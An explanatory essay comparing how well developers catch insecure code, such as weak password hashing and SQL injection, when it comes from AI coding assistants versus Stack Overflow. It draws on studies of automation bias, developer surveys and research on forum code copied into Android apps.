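# Do developers catch insecure code from AI assistants better than from forums?

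## How insecure code gets from a source into a program

For most of the 2010s, programmers borrowed a great deal of code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site founded in 2008 where anyone can post a programming problem or reply with a solution. Since the early 2020s they have turned increasingly to AI assistants such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, which suggest code or answer questions while a person writes the program. Both sources sometimes supply insecure code, which has a weakness an attacker could use. The weakness is easy to miss because the code can still run correctly. A login page that stores passwords badly still logs people in, so a developer who tests it will see nothing wrong.

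Insecure code usually has to get past several people or tools before it can do harm. For example, a developer building a website might need to store users' passwords. She searches a forum or asks an AI assistant, and gets back a dozen lines of code, which she can keep, edit or reject. If she works in a team, she then submits her change as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes, and a colleague reads it before it is added to the program. This step is called code review. Before the program is released, the team may also use static analysis, which automatically checks code for known weaknesses without running it.

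Plenty of code goes through fewer steps. Someone working alone has no reviewer. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and submits code changes with little step-by-step direction. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the first person to read it.

### Storing a password

If a site stores passwords as plain text, anyone who copies its database has every password and can try each one on the same person's email or bank account. The standard defence is to store only a hash of each password. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody has a practical way to reverse a good hash function. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

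A thief who steals password hashes can still guess the passwords. He hashes a candidate such as "123456", checks for a match among the stolen hashes, then tries the next candidate, so his progress depends heavily on how fast the hash function runs. MD5 and SHA-256, two widely used hash functions, are very fast by design, which helps when checking that a large file has arrived intact but makes passwords easier to guess. *Hashing passwords safely and securely*, a page in the official manual of the programming language PHP, advises against using either for passwords.

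Specops, a password-security firm, measured how many guesses per second a single RTX 5090 gaming graphics card could make, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*. The card made 219.5 billion against MD5, 27.7 billion against SHA-256, and 304,800 against bcrypt, which was designed to be slow. There are about 6.6 quadrillion possible passwords of eight keyboard characters. The card could try them all in eight and a half hours for MD5, under three days for SHA-256, and roughly 690 years for bcrypt. The bcrypt figure is for a light setting of 32 internal repetitions, and it would take even longer at 1,024, a common default.

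Real passwords can be cracked much faster than random ones because people choose predictable words and dates. Kaspersky's *Cracked in under a minute* (2026) covers 231 million leaked passwords hashed with MD5. One RTX 5090 graphics card could recover 48% of them within a minute and 60% within an hour. Kaspersky sells a password manager and has a reason to alarm its readers, but the result is unsurprising given the card's speed. A slow hash protects the many passwords that are neither obvious nor very long, but it doesn't protect "123456", which a thief tries first.

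The second defence is a salt, a random string that the site generates for each user, mixes into the password before hashing, and stores beside the result. Without salts, two people with the same password have the same hash, so a thief can look hashes up in a ready-made table and check each guess against the whole database at once. Kaspersky points out that cracking every password in such a collection takes little longer than cracking one. Salts force the thief to start again for each account. But a salt is not secret and does not slow an attack on a single account, so salted SHA-256 remains a poor choice.

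NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US government's standards institute, therefore require both defences, a salt and a suitable password-hashing scheme. Each hash should take as much computation as the site can handle, and the amount should rise as computers improve. Argon2 now ranks above bcrypt because, as *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2017) explains, bcrypt takes time but little memory, so an attacker can run many guesses at once on cheap hardware. Argon2 also requires substantial memory. *Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage* (Whited, 2026), a working draft for the body that sets internet standards, calls for at least two gibibytes per hash, which would limit a card with 32 gigabytes to about fifteen guesses at a time. The draft recommends Argon2 for all new systems and accepts bcrypt only in old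 ones.

Good advice on this subject also goes out of date, so code that met the standard when it was written can be insecure today. PBKDF2, an older scheme, repeats a fast hash many times to slow it down. Naiakshina and colleagues report that NIST once recommended at least 1,000 repetitions and by 2017 recommended at least 10,000. Whited sets the minimum at 600,000.

SQL injection, another weakness common in studies of insecure code, arises when a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a user typed. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the database's command language, into a name field can then make the database return everyone's records. The usual remedy, illustrated in OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, is a parameterized query. The developer writes the command first and passes the user's text in separately, so the database treats that text only as data.

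Researchers label such faults using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of types of software weakness. SQL injection is CWE-89 and weak hashing is CWE-328. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second. In *Just another copy and paste?*, Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) asked ChatGPT Java security questions that people had posted on Stack Overflow. Weak hashing and risky cryptography were the most common weaknesses in both sources.

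### Counting what gets through

How much insecure code a source offers and how much of it people stop are separate quantities. The supply rate is the share of code offered by a source that is insecure. The catch rate is the share of insecure code offered to a person that the person rejects or repairs. A developer has a catch rate, and so does a reviewer, whose rate applies only to what the developer let through. Together with the volume of code they give the number of insecure pieces that reach users:

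insecure pieces shipped = pieces taken up for consideration × supply rate × (1 − developer's catch rate) × (1 − reviewer's catch rate)

The figures in the following table are invented, and they leave the reviewer out for the moment.

| Source (invented figures) | Pieces considered | Supply rate | Insecure pieces offered | Developer's catch rate | Insecure pieces that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
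| Forum | 100 | 50% | 50 | 30% | 35 |
| AI assistant | 100 | 40% | 40 | 10% | 36 |
| AI assistant, twice the code | 200 | 40% | 80 | 10% | 72 |

In this example, a smaller share of the assistant's code is insecure, but slightly more insecure pieces get through from the assistant than from the forum. If the assistant also doubles the amount of code a developer takes up, that number roughly doubles to 72, compared with the forum's 35. To match the forum's result, developers would have to catch 12.5% of the assistant's insecure pieces at equal volume and just over 56% at double the volume. A study that measures only the supply rate could find the assistant safer in all of these cases.

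Adding a reviewer who catches the same share of insecure code from both sources would reduce every figure in the last column by the same proportion, so the ranking would not change. A reviewer who caught half of the 72 would bring the total back to 36, its level before the volume doubled, but would have to read twice as much code.

The formula simplifies in ways that affect how to read the experiments. The insecure pieces a developer misses are probably harder to spot, so a reviewer may catch a smaller share of them than of a fresh sample. The formula also counts a table of plain-text passwords and a minor lapse as one piece each. Finally, it covers only code from the source, so it leaves out any equally insecure code that a developer writes and ships after rejecting a bad snippet.

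A third number, the acceptance rate, is the share of all AI suggestions, secure or insecure, that a developer keeps. Reports on AI assistants often include it because the tools can log it automatically. The catch rate can't be calculated from the acceptance rate, though it is easy to assume that one is 100% minus the other. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 40 of them insecure, and the developer keeps 30. The acceptance rate is 30%, but the catch rate could be anywhere from 100%, if all 30 are secure, to 25%, if all 30 are insecure and the developer rejected only the other 10 insecure suggestions.

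### What the reader sees beside the code

A developer deciding whether to use code for storing passwords rarely judges the code alone. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) describes what a Stack Overflow thread displays alongside the code. It shows a score based on votes for and against the answer, a tick if the person who asked has accepted it, the date, the number of views, comments from other users, and the author's reputation, which rises by ten points with every vote in favour of an answer. The same page also shows other answers to the question, so someone who finds MD5 in the first answer may find bcrypt in the second, along with an argument about which to use.

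An explicit warning is most likely to appear in the comments. *Are Comments on Stack Overflow Well Organized for Easy Retrieval by Developers* (2021) lists an answer's obsolescence among the things that comments point out. But readers can miss a warning even after someone has posted it. *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains that Stack Overflow sorts the comments under an answer by votes and then by age, and hides those that rank below the top five. A late objection with no votes can easily be hidden. Late objections are also likely, because most comments are posted after the asker has accepted an answer, according to *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow Not Enough*.

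Votes are a poor guide to security. Chen and colleagues labelled 1,429 Java answers on security topics as secure or insecure. The insecure answers had a higher average score, 14 against 5, but they also had about twice as many views, which may explain part of the gap. Accepted answers were no more secure than the rest, since 45% of them were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. Among 72 answers from users with very high reputations, 26 were insecure. The sample came from Java posts of 2008 to 2017 whose code appeared more than once on the site, and other topics may look different, though people vote for code that solves their problem whether or not it is secure.

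Developers still rely on these signals, sometimes with good results. Naiakshina and colleagues had computer science students write the registration code for a social network. One student who chose bcrypt explained that it "has a high vote in some cryptography website".

An AI assistant shows developers much less alongside its code than a forum does. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *It would work for me too*, describe how GitHub Copilot at the time displayed suggestions as "ghost text" where the developer was typing, with alternatives for some of them. A chat assistant typically returns one complete answer with a confident explanation. Neither shows a score, an author's track record, or objections from other users. The assistant's code fits the request and often uses names already in the developer's program, whereas a forum answer addresses somebody else's problem and usually needs some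 adapting. Experiments are needed to determine how far this close fit encourages automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself.

Code from an assistant comes without a date, which may matter more than it seems. The model behind the first Copilot learned from a large body of existing code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their projects. Such code spans many years, during which security advice has changed. If an assistant suggests running PBKDF2 with 1,000 repetitions, the suggestion looks as current as any other. On a forum, the same code might carry a date from 2011, which would give a reader who knows how quickly this advice ages a reason to check it.

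Some developers make up for the lack of signals by going back to other people. Cheng and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2022 and found that they used experiences shared in online communities to work out what the tools could do and how far to trust a given suggestion. The researchers recruited the interviewees from people who already followed or joined such discussions, so the interviews don't show how common the habit is. They then showed 11 developers a mockup of Copilot with community signals built in, to gather ideas for its design. A developer can also ask the assistant for a second version, or for the weaknesses in the first. But unless the answer happens to include a warning, the developer has to think of asking, whereas on a forum somebody may already have raised the objection.

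## Three answers and what each predicts

Catching insecure code takes three steps. A developer has to look for security problems, recognise the weakness, and then act on it by rejecting or repairing the code. Her catch rate is roughly the product of how often she manages each one:

catch rate ≈ share of insecure pieces she checks for security × share of those whose weakness she recognises × share of those she then rejects or repairs

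With invented figures of 40%, 50% and 90%, the catch rate is 18%. The formula leaves out cases where developers reject insecure code for reasons other than security, such as a snippet that doesn't run.

The disagreement about AI assistants is mostly about which of these steps the source of the code affects. Some people expect developers to catch fewer weaknesses in AI code than in forum code, because they check AI code less and defer to the assistant more. Others expect developers to catch at least as many, because they distrust AI and check its code more carefully. A third group thinks the source matters little, because checking depends on the task and recognising a weakness depends on what the developer knows.

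### The case that people catch less from AI

A developer who has to adapt a forum answer may notice a weakness while reading it closely. An assistant's code needs less adapting and comes with nothing that would make her hesitate.

Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024 for *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*. Several of the interviewees' remarks support this view. Some complained that assistants always sound confident, even when a suggestion is wrong or insecure. Many said that wrong suggestions are hard to recognise. One with almost no experience in Rust pointed out that he could ask ChatGPT for Rust code but wouldn't be able to tell whether it was correct.

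The loss of the forum's signals is the weaker half of the argument. Votes favoured insecure answers in Chen and colleagues' sample, so a developer who no longer sees votes might otherwise have been misled by them. Dates, comments and competing answers are more likely to help, but only if the developer reads them.

The stronger half is automation bias, which researchers studied in cockpits and hospitals long before AI assistants existed. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice even though other information contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, describes an error of commission by a nurse who noticed that the display on a drug-dispensing cabinet disagreed with a handwritten entry in the patient's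 medication record, and trusted the display.

A developer would make an error of commission if she accepted an assistant's SHA-256 code for storing passwords even though her company's guidelines require bcrypt. She would make an error of omission if she assumed that code open to SQL injection was safe because the assistant gave no warning. That assumption is tempting because assistants do sometimes add warnings.

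A related problem is complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little, usually because it has worked well so far. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people's manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. They concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. In the formula, complacency reduces how often a developer checks the code. Automation bias can also stop her from acting on a problem she has noticed, as it did with the nurse.

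### What studies of pilots and doctors found

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, screened 13,821 papers from several fields and reviewed the 74 that met their criteria. Wrong advice from clinical decision-support systems, which suggest diagnoses or treatments, raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so clinicians who would otherwise get 20 cases in 100 wrong would get about 25 wrong. According to PSQH, the same team found that clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for wrong advice between 6% and 11% of the time. The second figure measures the bias more directly because it includes only people who had the right answer first.

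A later experiment found a far larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists, so bad advice explains only part of the gap, and the result isn't directly comparable with the 26%.

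Workload makes the problem worse. Goddard and colleagues list heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that affect automation bias. In her doctoral thesis, Kate Goddard cites experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people under time pressure cross-checked the machine less. She also reports that people rely more on decision aids as a task approaches the limit of what they can handle. A developer writing unfamiliar password code the day before a deadline faces both conditions.

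Reviewers disagree about whether experience makes people less likely to over-rely on automation. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency. Most of the studies in Goddard's thesis suggest that people with more experience of a task rely on automation less. In one of them, by Dreiseitl and Binder, physicians changed their diagnosis in 24% of the cases where a decision-support system disagreed with them, and the more experienced physicians did so slightly less often. But PSQH notes that growing familiarity with a technology can make clinicians doubt their own instincts and accept its errors. The radiologists' results fit most of this evidence, in that expertise in the task reduced the damage without removing it. Years of using an AI assistant are different from expertise in the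 task, and may not help at all.

The evidence on warnings conflicts more sharply. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Yet *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes a flight simulation in which participants who were told about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. Goddard describes an experiment by Bahner in which people who experienced rare machine failures during training later cross-checked the machine's advice more. She also reports that Skitka and colleagues reduced automation bias by making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These findings may be compatible if warnings can reduce the bias without preventing it. If so, a general reminder to be careful with AI code is likely to help less than practice at finding real flaws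 in it.

A second person may not help much either. *Check the box!* reports that in the same flight simulation, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Code reviewers, however, usually read the change later and separately, so they have a better chance of forming an independent view.

### Whether the bias carries over to code

These studies are hard to apply here mainly because they concern advice from machines, while the question is whether people check a machine's code less carefully than a stranger's. Developers may defer just as readily to a forum answer with 200 votes. Strong automation bias in programming therefore wouldn't necessarily make developers worse at catching insecure code from AI assistants than from forums.

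Automation bias is also hard to distinguish from ignorance. A trained radiologist who follows a wrong suggestion about a mammogram gives up a judgement she could have made herself. But a developer who has never learned that MD5 is unsuitable for passwords would miss the weakness wherever she found the code. To demonstrate automation bias in programming, researchers would have to show that similar developers catch the same flaw more often when the code comes from a source other than an AI assistant.

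People's trust in a machine also depends on how often they see it fail, and the older research on this partly supports the optimists. Goddard cites a study by Sanchez suggesting that people rely less on automation that errs frequently and at random than on automation that has worked well for a long time. She also cites Muir, who found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust. Users of AI assistants in 2023 saw plenty of such signs. One director whom Klemmer and colleagues interviewed thought everything his team had taken from AI had needed at least subtle changes. Assistants have since become much more reliable, which brings a developer's situation closer to a pilot's.

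However, a developer learns about an assistant mostly by seeing whether its code works. If the code runs correctly 50 times in a row, she has good reason to trust it to run the next time, but she has learned almost nothing about its security, because most weaknesses cause no visible failure. She could easily start trusting the code to be secure as well. This may be the best reason to expect automation bias in programming, and it applies more to an assistant she uses all day than to a series of strangers on a forum.

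It is less clear that fluent writing makes the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that generative AI's confident language strengthens automation bias, but none of the clinical studies it covers tested this directly.

### The case that people catch as much or more from AI

The opposing view is based on what developers say about these tools. In *An Investigation of Online Developer Discussions About Generative AI Programming Assistants*, a poster at the 2024 SOUPS conference on usable privacy and security, Ludden, Burton and Votipka reviewed Reddit posts and comments. When someone described using AI to write code, others often replied that it produces bad code. The researchers suggest that this scepticism may be an advantage over Stack Overflow, where earlier studies found that developers copied insecure code without suspicion.

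The interviews by Klemmer and colleagues support the same conclusion. Most interviewees mistrusted AI suggestions, and almost all said they read the code for problems before using it. Many then ran it and fixed whatever failed, and about half also mentioned review by a colleague. Almost all held the person using the assistant responsible for any weakness that reached users. This matters because accountability reduced automation bias in the laboratory.

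Surveys show the same distrust on a larger scale. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports that 46% of developers did not trust the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) adds that 33% trusted it and 3% trusted it highly. In a 2025 survey of 1,095 people by the developers of Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, 45% distrusted AI output.

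These figures may already be out of date. Stack Overflow (2026) has published a newer survey with 30,903 responses. The software training company Ardan Labs says in *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) that it shows where confidence is growing. The respondents also don't represent all developers. Our World in Data notes that anyone can take part and Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. People who still follow a programming forum may be warier of AI assistants, its main competitor, than developers who have left.

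Fewer surveys ask about checking. Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI*, surveyed 105 people in mid-2024, about half of them students, hobbyists, freelancers or others who did not call themselves professional developers. They asked respondents to compare AI-generated code with code they wrote themselves:

| Statement about AI-generated code | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
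|---|---|---|---|
| I am more cautious about deploying it | 61% | 26% | 13% |
| I spend more time on security reviews | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| I find its logic less challenging to understand | 29% | 30% | 41% |

The drop from 61% to 44% suggests that caution doesn't always lead to extra checking. Distrust hasn't stopped people from using the tools. ADTmag reports that 84% of Stack Overflow's respondents in 2025 used AI tools or planned to, up from 76%, and 47% used them daily. We can't tell from the surveys whether someone who distrusts a tool but uses it every day checks everything it produces or has decided that occasional errors are worth the time saved.

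The comparison in the table is also the wrong one for this purpose. People may well check AI code more than their own, but they may have checked forum code more than their own too. About half of the people Klemmer and colleagues interviewed now use assistants in place of search engines and sites such as Stack Overflow, and they could have kept their old checking habits. Claims about carelessness with forum code come mostly from studies of what people copied, while claims about care with AI code come from what people say they do, which is easier to exaggerate. Klemmer and colleagues warn that their interviewees may have overstated how much they validate AI code.

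The interviewees were unusually security-minded. To take part, they had to deal with software security at least sometimes. They scored an average of 55.4 on a questionnaire about confidence in secure development, compared with 24.1 for freelance developers in earlier research. Many feared that other developers would trust AI blindly. They may have been right, and if so, we can't infer much about how other developers behave from the interviewees' habits.

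The poster adds less independent support than it seems to. Ludden, Burton and Votipka also co-authored the interview study, which includes its own review of 190 Reddit posts and comments with much the same results. Only two of those posts and none of the comments were specifically about security; the scepticism was mostly about low-quality code in general.

Distrust could raise the catch rate even among developers who can't recognise a weakness. A developer who rejects half of an assistant's suggestions at random will catch about half of the insecure ones. She will also reject about half of the secure ones, and whatever she writes instead may be no safer. She would look vigilant in an experiment that counts only rejected flaws, so a good experiment also records how often developers reject secure code.

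### The case that the source matters little

The third view is that developers concentrate on making code work, wherever it comes from. They look for security problems when someone asks them to or when security is part of their job, and their training limits what they find. If so, both the pessimists and the optimists overestimate how much developers think about security.

The interviews that the optimists cite also support this account. Almost everyone Klemmer and colleagues interviewed said they inspected AI code, but most were more concerned with whether it worked than with whether it was secure. One did not check security at all. Another thought security was not a concern because he generated only a few lines at a time, but a few lines are enough to store a password insecurely with MD5. Many of them ran the code next, which would not reveal that kind of weakness. Some also reviewed AI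 code the same way as human code. One director explained, "The same rules apply as every other piece of code you write."

Expertise seems to affect what people notice. A security expert in the same interviews reported finding mistakes in most AI-generated snippets, including passwords stored without a hash or a salt. The director often saw poor code but rarely noticed glaring security vulnerabilities. The two may have asked for different kinds of code, so this is only an illustration, but it fits the idea that recognition depends on the reader's knowledge.

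Expertise also limits how much distrust can improve a developer's catch rate. Suppose that distrust doubles the share of insecure pieces she checks for security, from 20% to 40%, and that she acts on every weakness she recognises. If she recognises half of them, her catch rate rises from 10% to 20%. If she recognises one in ten, it rises from 2% to 4%, and most of her extra effort is wasted. Complacency can also do less damage when expertise is low, because a catch rate of 2% can fall by at most two percentage points.

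A security instruction can have two separate effects. Telling the developer that the code must be secure may raise her catch rate, while telling the assistant may lower the supply rate by changing what it offers. A few of Klemmer and colleagues' interviewees said that ChatGPT left out security measures unless they asked for them. A developer who passes the instruction on to the assistant could end up with safer code without getting any better at judging it.

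The third view also has a gap. Developers put function first, which explains why catch rates might be low for both sources but doesn't show that they are equal. Low rates also make differences hard to detect. If 50 developers each received one insecure snippet from a forum and another 50 received one from an assistant, catch rates of 10% and 5% would produce about five catches in the first group and two or three in the second. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small, so finding no significant difference in an experiment of that size would be weak evidence that the source doesn't matter.

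There are also hints that AI changes the role of expertise. Kudriavtseva and colleagues asked people to rate their proficiency in secure coding with and without AI tools. Among those with the longest experience, 70% called themselves advanced without AI and only 10% with it, while some of the students rated themselves higher with AI. The correlation between experience and proficiency fell from 0.94 without AI to almost zero with it. The averages for the survey's six experience groups reproduce both correlations, so each probably rests on six data points rather than 105 and is weaker evidence than it looks. The ratings are also self-assessments. Still, if novices feel more capable with an assistant while experts feel less so, the assistant could make novices less vigilant and experts more vigilant, and an average across both groups would conceal the change.

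### How to tell the three apart

The most direct test is to give developers code with a planted flaw and count how many catch it. To separate the three views, researchers have to present the same flawed code as an assistant's in some trials and as a forum's in others, because a low catch rate measured only on AI code is compatible with all three.

Many experiments instead compare the finished programs of people who worked with and without AI, which mixes the catch rate with the supply rate.

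In code review, pessimists expect the reviewer to skim a polished AI-written pull request, much as the developer who submitted it did. Optimists expect a wary reviewer to catch what a careless developer missed. On the third view, the outcome depends on whether the reviewer has security knowledge and a reason to use it.

Provenance labels allow the cleanest experiment, because researchers can keep the code identical and change only the label saying who wrote it. The experiment can also separate two explanations the pessimists give. If developers defer to AI because they trust it, an AI label should lower the catch rate. If they miss flaws because AI code reads smoothly and fits the program, the label should make no difference. A null result would therefore count against the optimists and against the pessimists' explanation based on trust, but not against the one based on the code itself.

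| Test | People catch less from AI | People catch as much or more from AI | The source matters little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Lower catch rate for AI code than for the same code from a forum | Equal or higher catch rate for AI code | Similar catch rates; expertise and security instructions matter more |
| Finished code with and without AI | Less secure with AI, unless AI's supply rate is low enough to compensate | No less secure with AI if supply rates are equal | Differences follow the supply rate |
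| Second-person review | Reviewers miss more in AI-written code | Reviewers catch as much or more in AI-written code | Similar catch rates; the reviewer's knowledge and instructions decide |
| Provenance labels | An AI label lowers the catch rate if belief in AI is the cause, and has no effect if fluency is | An AI label raises the catch rate | Little or no effect |

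## What happened when developers copied insecure code from forums

To compare how well developers catch insecure code from AI assistants and from forums, researchers need to know how much of it developers caught on forums. Most of the evidence dates from 2015 to 2021 and concerns either Android apps or encryption code in Java. The main studies recorded what developers wrote in experiments, what turned up in published software, and what people said about their own copying, but none measured what share of the insecure code developers caught.

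### Four sources compared in a laboratory

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known experiment, first published in 2016. They began by emailing a survey to 50,000 developers from Google's app store, and 295 completed it. Most of those who had looked up encryption, or the certificates that prove a server's identity, said they solved these problems much as they solved any other. Search engines and Stack Overflow were popular sources for all these problems.

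The researchers then brought 54 people with some Android programming experience into a laboratory; 89% were students. Each person received a half-finished app and four tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each task. One group could consult only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, and another only two books. The rest could use the books and anything online. The researchers had checked that every source contained a secure solution to each task, and the instructions they gave participants did not mention security.

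Every task had at least one solution that worked but was insecure. One task required participants to save a user's login details on the phone. An app can keep such data in a private area or in a file that every other app can read, and the login works either way. Another required them to set up an encrypted connection to a server whose certificate carried the wrong name. An easy way to clear the resulting error is to accept any certificate, which lets an attacker pose as the server and read what the app sends.

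Participants with Stack Overflow completed 67% of the tasks, about as many as those with books (66%) and far more than those with the official documentation (40%). But only about half of their working solutions were secure:

| Source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure | Share secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 | 86% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 | 73% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 | 66% |
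| Stack Overflow only | 35 | 18 | 17 | 51% |

Developers limited to Stack Overflow wrote significantly less secure code than those limited to the official documentation or books. Their code did not differ significantly in security from that of developers who could choose any source, perhaps because those developers also ended up using Stack Overflow. They spent time reading the official documentation, but as the deadline approached they often pasted in a snippet from the forum.

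The percentages overstate the documentation's advantage. The documentation and Stack Overflow groups were about the same size, and each group produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 14 more insecure solutions than the documentation group. People with the documentation could often explain the secure approach but couldn't turn it into working code. Outside a laboratory, they would presumably have looked elsewhere, so banning the forum would probably have improved security by less than the gap between 51% and 86% suggests.

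The source seems to have affected what participants found more than how often they thought about security. The researchers asked everyone to think aloud, and in 79% of tasks the participant never mentioned security. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had considered it in 60% of tasks. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups. This fits the view that checking depends on the task and the person, although with 13 or 14 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Thinking about security may well have helped. Of the 16 people who mentioned it while working on the login details, seven finished with working code, and all seven had stored the details securely.

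Professional experience made little difference to how secure the code was. The 14 participants who worked or had recently worked as programmers completed more tasks than the others, but on average 69% of their working solutions were secure, compared with 66% for everyone else. Either expertise matters less than proponents of the third view think, or general programming experience doesn't provide the relevant kind.

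Some participants looked for weaknesses in the code, recognised them, and used the code anyway. One said "I know this is a very bad idea" before doing so, and another said that nobody should do this in a real app. They might have behaved differently with real users' data at stake.

The experiment's closest evidence for a catch rate is its record of the pages participants read. They opened 139 Stack Overflow threads, of which 41 were relevant and 20 contained code ready to paste. Ten of those 20 had only insecure code, seven had only secure code, and three had both. Thirteen of the 20 therefore contained insecure code, and about half of the working solutions from the Stack Overflow group were insecure. Developers who caught very little insecure code would produce roughly this result. But a catch rate can't be calculated from these figures, because participants who were free to choose their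 sources opened some of the threads, people may have written part of the code themselves, and nobody recorded which snippets each person considered and rejected.

In *You Get Where You're Looking for*, a summary of the 2016 paper, Mazurek writes that 17% of the 139 threads contained secure code. The detailed counts show that the figure is seven of the 41 relevant threads, excluding three that had both secure and insecure code. A participant who found a relevant thread with code to paste had about an even chance of finding a secure example in it.

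### Tracing snippets into published apps

Laboratory participants have no customers to protect, so their choices may not show what code reaches the public. For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues searched published Android apps for code that also appeared on the forum.

Researchers collected about 4,000 snippets that used security functions from all the Android questions and answers on Stack Overflow as of March 2016. Reviewers labelled 1,360 of these as secure or insecure, and the researchers used the labels to train a program to classify the rest. It classified 30% of all the snippets as insecure. In one test, about 90% of the snippets it flagged were insecure, and it found about three-quarters of the insecure ones.

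Finding the snippets in apps was harder, because app stores distribute compiled programs, not the code developers wrote. The researchers converted the snippets and 1.3 million free apps into graphs showing how each instruction depends on data from others. An app's graph matched a snippet's if it was at least 91% similar and contained all of the snippet's security function names and fixed values, such as the name of an encryption method. The search could therefore find a snippet even if a developer had reordered its lines or added a few.

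It found security-related code from Stack Overflow in 200,672 of the apps (15.4%), and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 97.9% of the copied snippets were insecure. One snippet, which makes an app accept any certificate, appeared in 180,388 apps. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941. Outside encrypted connections, the balance between secure and insecure code was much more even:

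| Purpose of the code | Apps with an insecure snippet | Apps with a secure snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections | 183,268 | 441 |
| Encryption with a single shared key | 21,239 | 19,452 |
| Random numbers | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Encryption with a public and a private key | 114 | 698 |
| Hashing | 14 | 4,012 |

The hashing figures are kinder than they should be, because the reviewers' rules would accept SHA-256 for passwords.

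It is also unclear how many developers took the most common snippet from Stack Overflow. The snippet is a few nearly empty functions with standard names. The search identified it by those features, so it would also have matched apps whose developers wrote the same functions themselves. Code in questions matched 198,347 apps, while code in answers matched only 40,786. People who ask for help often paste code they already have, which may come from a tutorial or another site. Fischer and colleagues accept that a third source could have supplied both the forum and the apps. They think this is unlikely, partly because snippets with more views on Stack Overflow also appeared in more apps.

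Even if every match were a copy, the study would show how far insecure code spread, not how often developers caught it. Suppose each of the 180,388 apps with the most common snippet had a different developer. The share of developers who rejected or repaired the snippet would be about 10% if 200,000 had considered using it, and about 90% if 1.8 million had. The number of matching apps would be the same in both cases, because a developer who rejects a snippet leaves no trace of it in the app. Developers who copy the snippet and repair the flaw may also not be counted, since the repaired version may no longer match.

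### Votes, repetition and warnings

Votes are at best a weak indicator of whether an answer is secure. Chen and colleagues found that insecure answers had higher scores, but other samples don't confirm this. In the 2017 app study, Fischer and colleagues found almost no difference, with an average score of 4.8 for secure answers and 4.4 for insecure ones. In Acar and colleagues' laboratory study, among the threads that participants opened, those with secure code had more votes, but the difference could have been due to chance.

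Comparing several answers doesn't help a reader if different people keep posting the same mistake. Chen and colleagues grouped near-identical snippets and found an average of 3.8 copies in each insecure group and 3.0 in each secure one, so a reader would find somewhat more agreement among insecure answers. Some users had reposted their code to answer more questions, which earns reputation points. Answers about encrypted connections were the worst, with 70% of 505 insecure. The forum didn't improve much over time, and at least 41% of the answers in the sample were insecure in every year from 2008 to 2017.

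Warnings in the comments did not obviously deter copying. In the 2017 app study, insecure snippets with a security warning appeared in more apps than those without one. The snippet found in 180,388 apps had such warnings. This doesn't mean that warnings encouraged copying, because a popular snippet has more readers to copy it and more to notice its flaws. Insecure answers with warnings averaged 16,534 views, while those without averaged 10,001. Some developers may also have copied the code before anyone objected.

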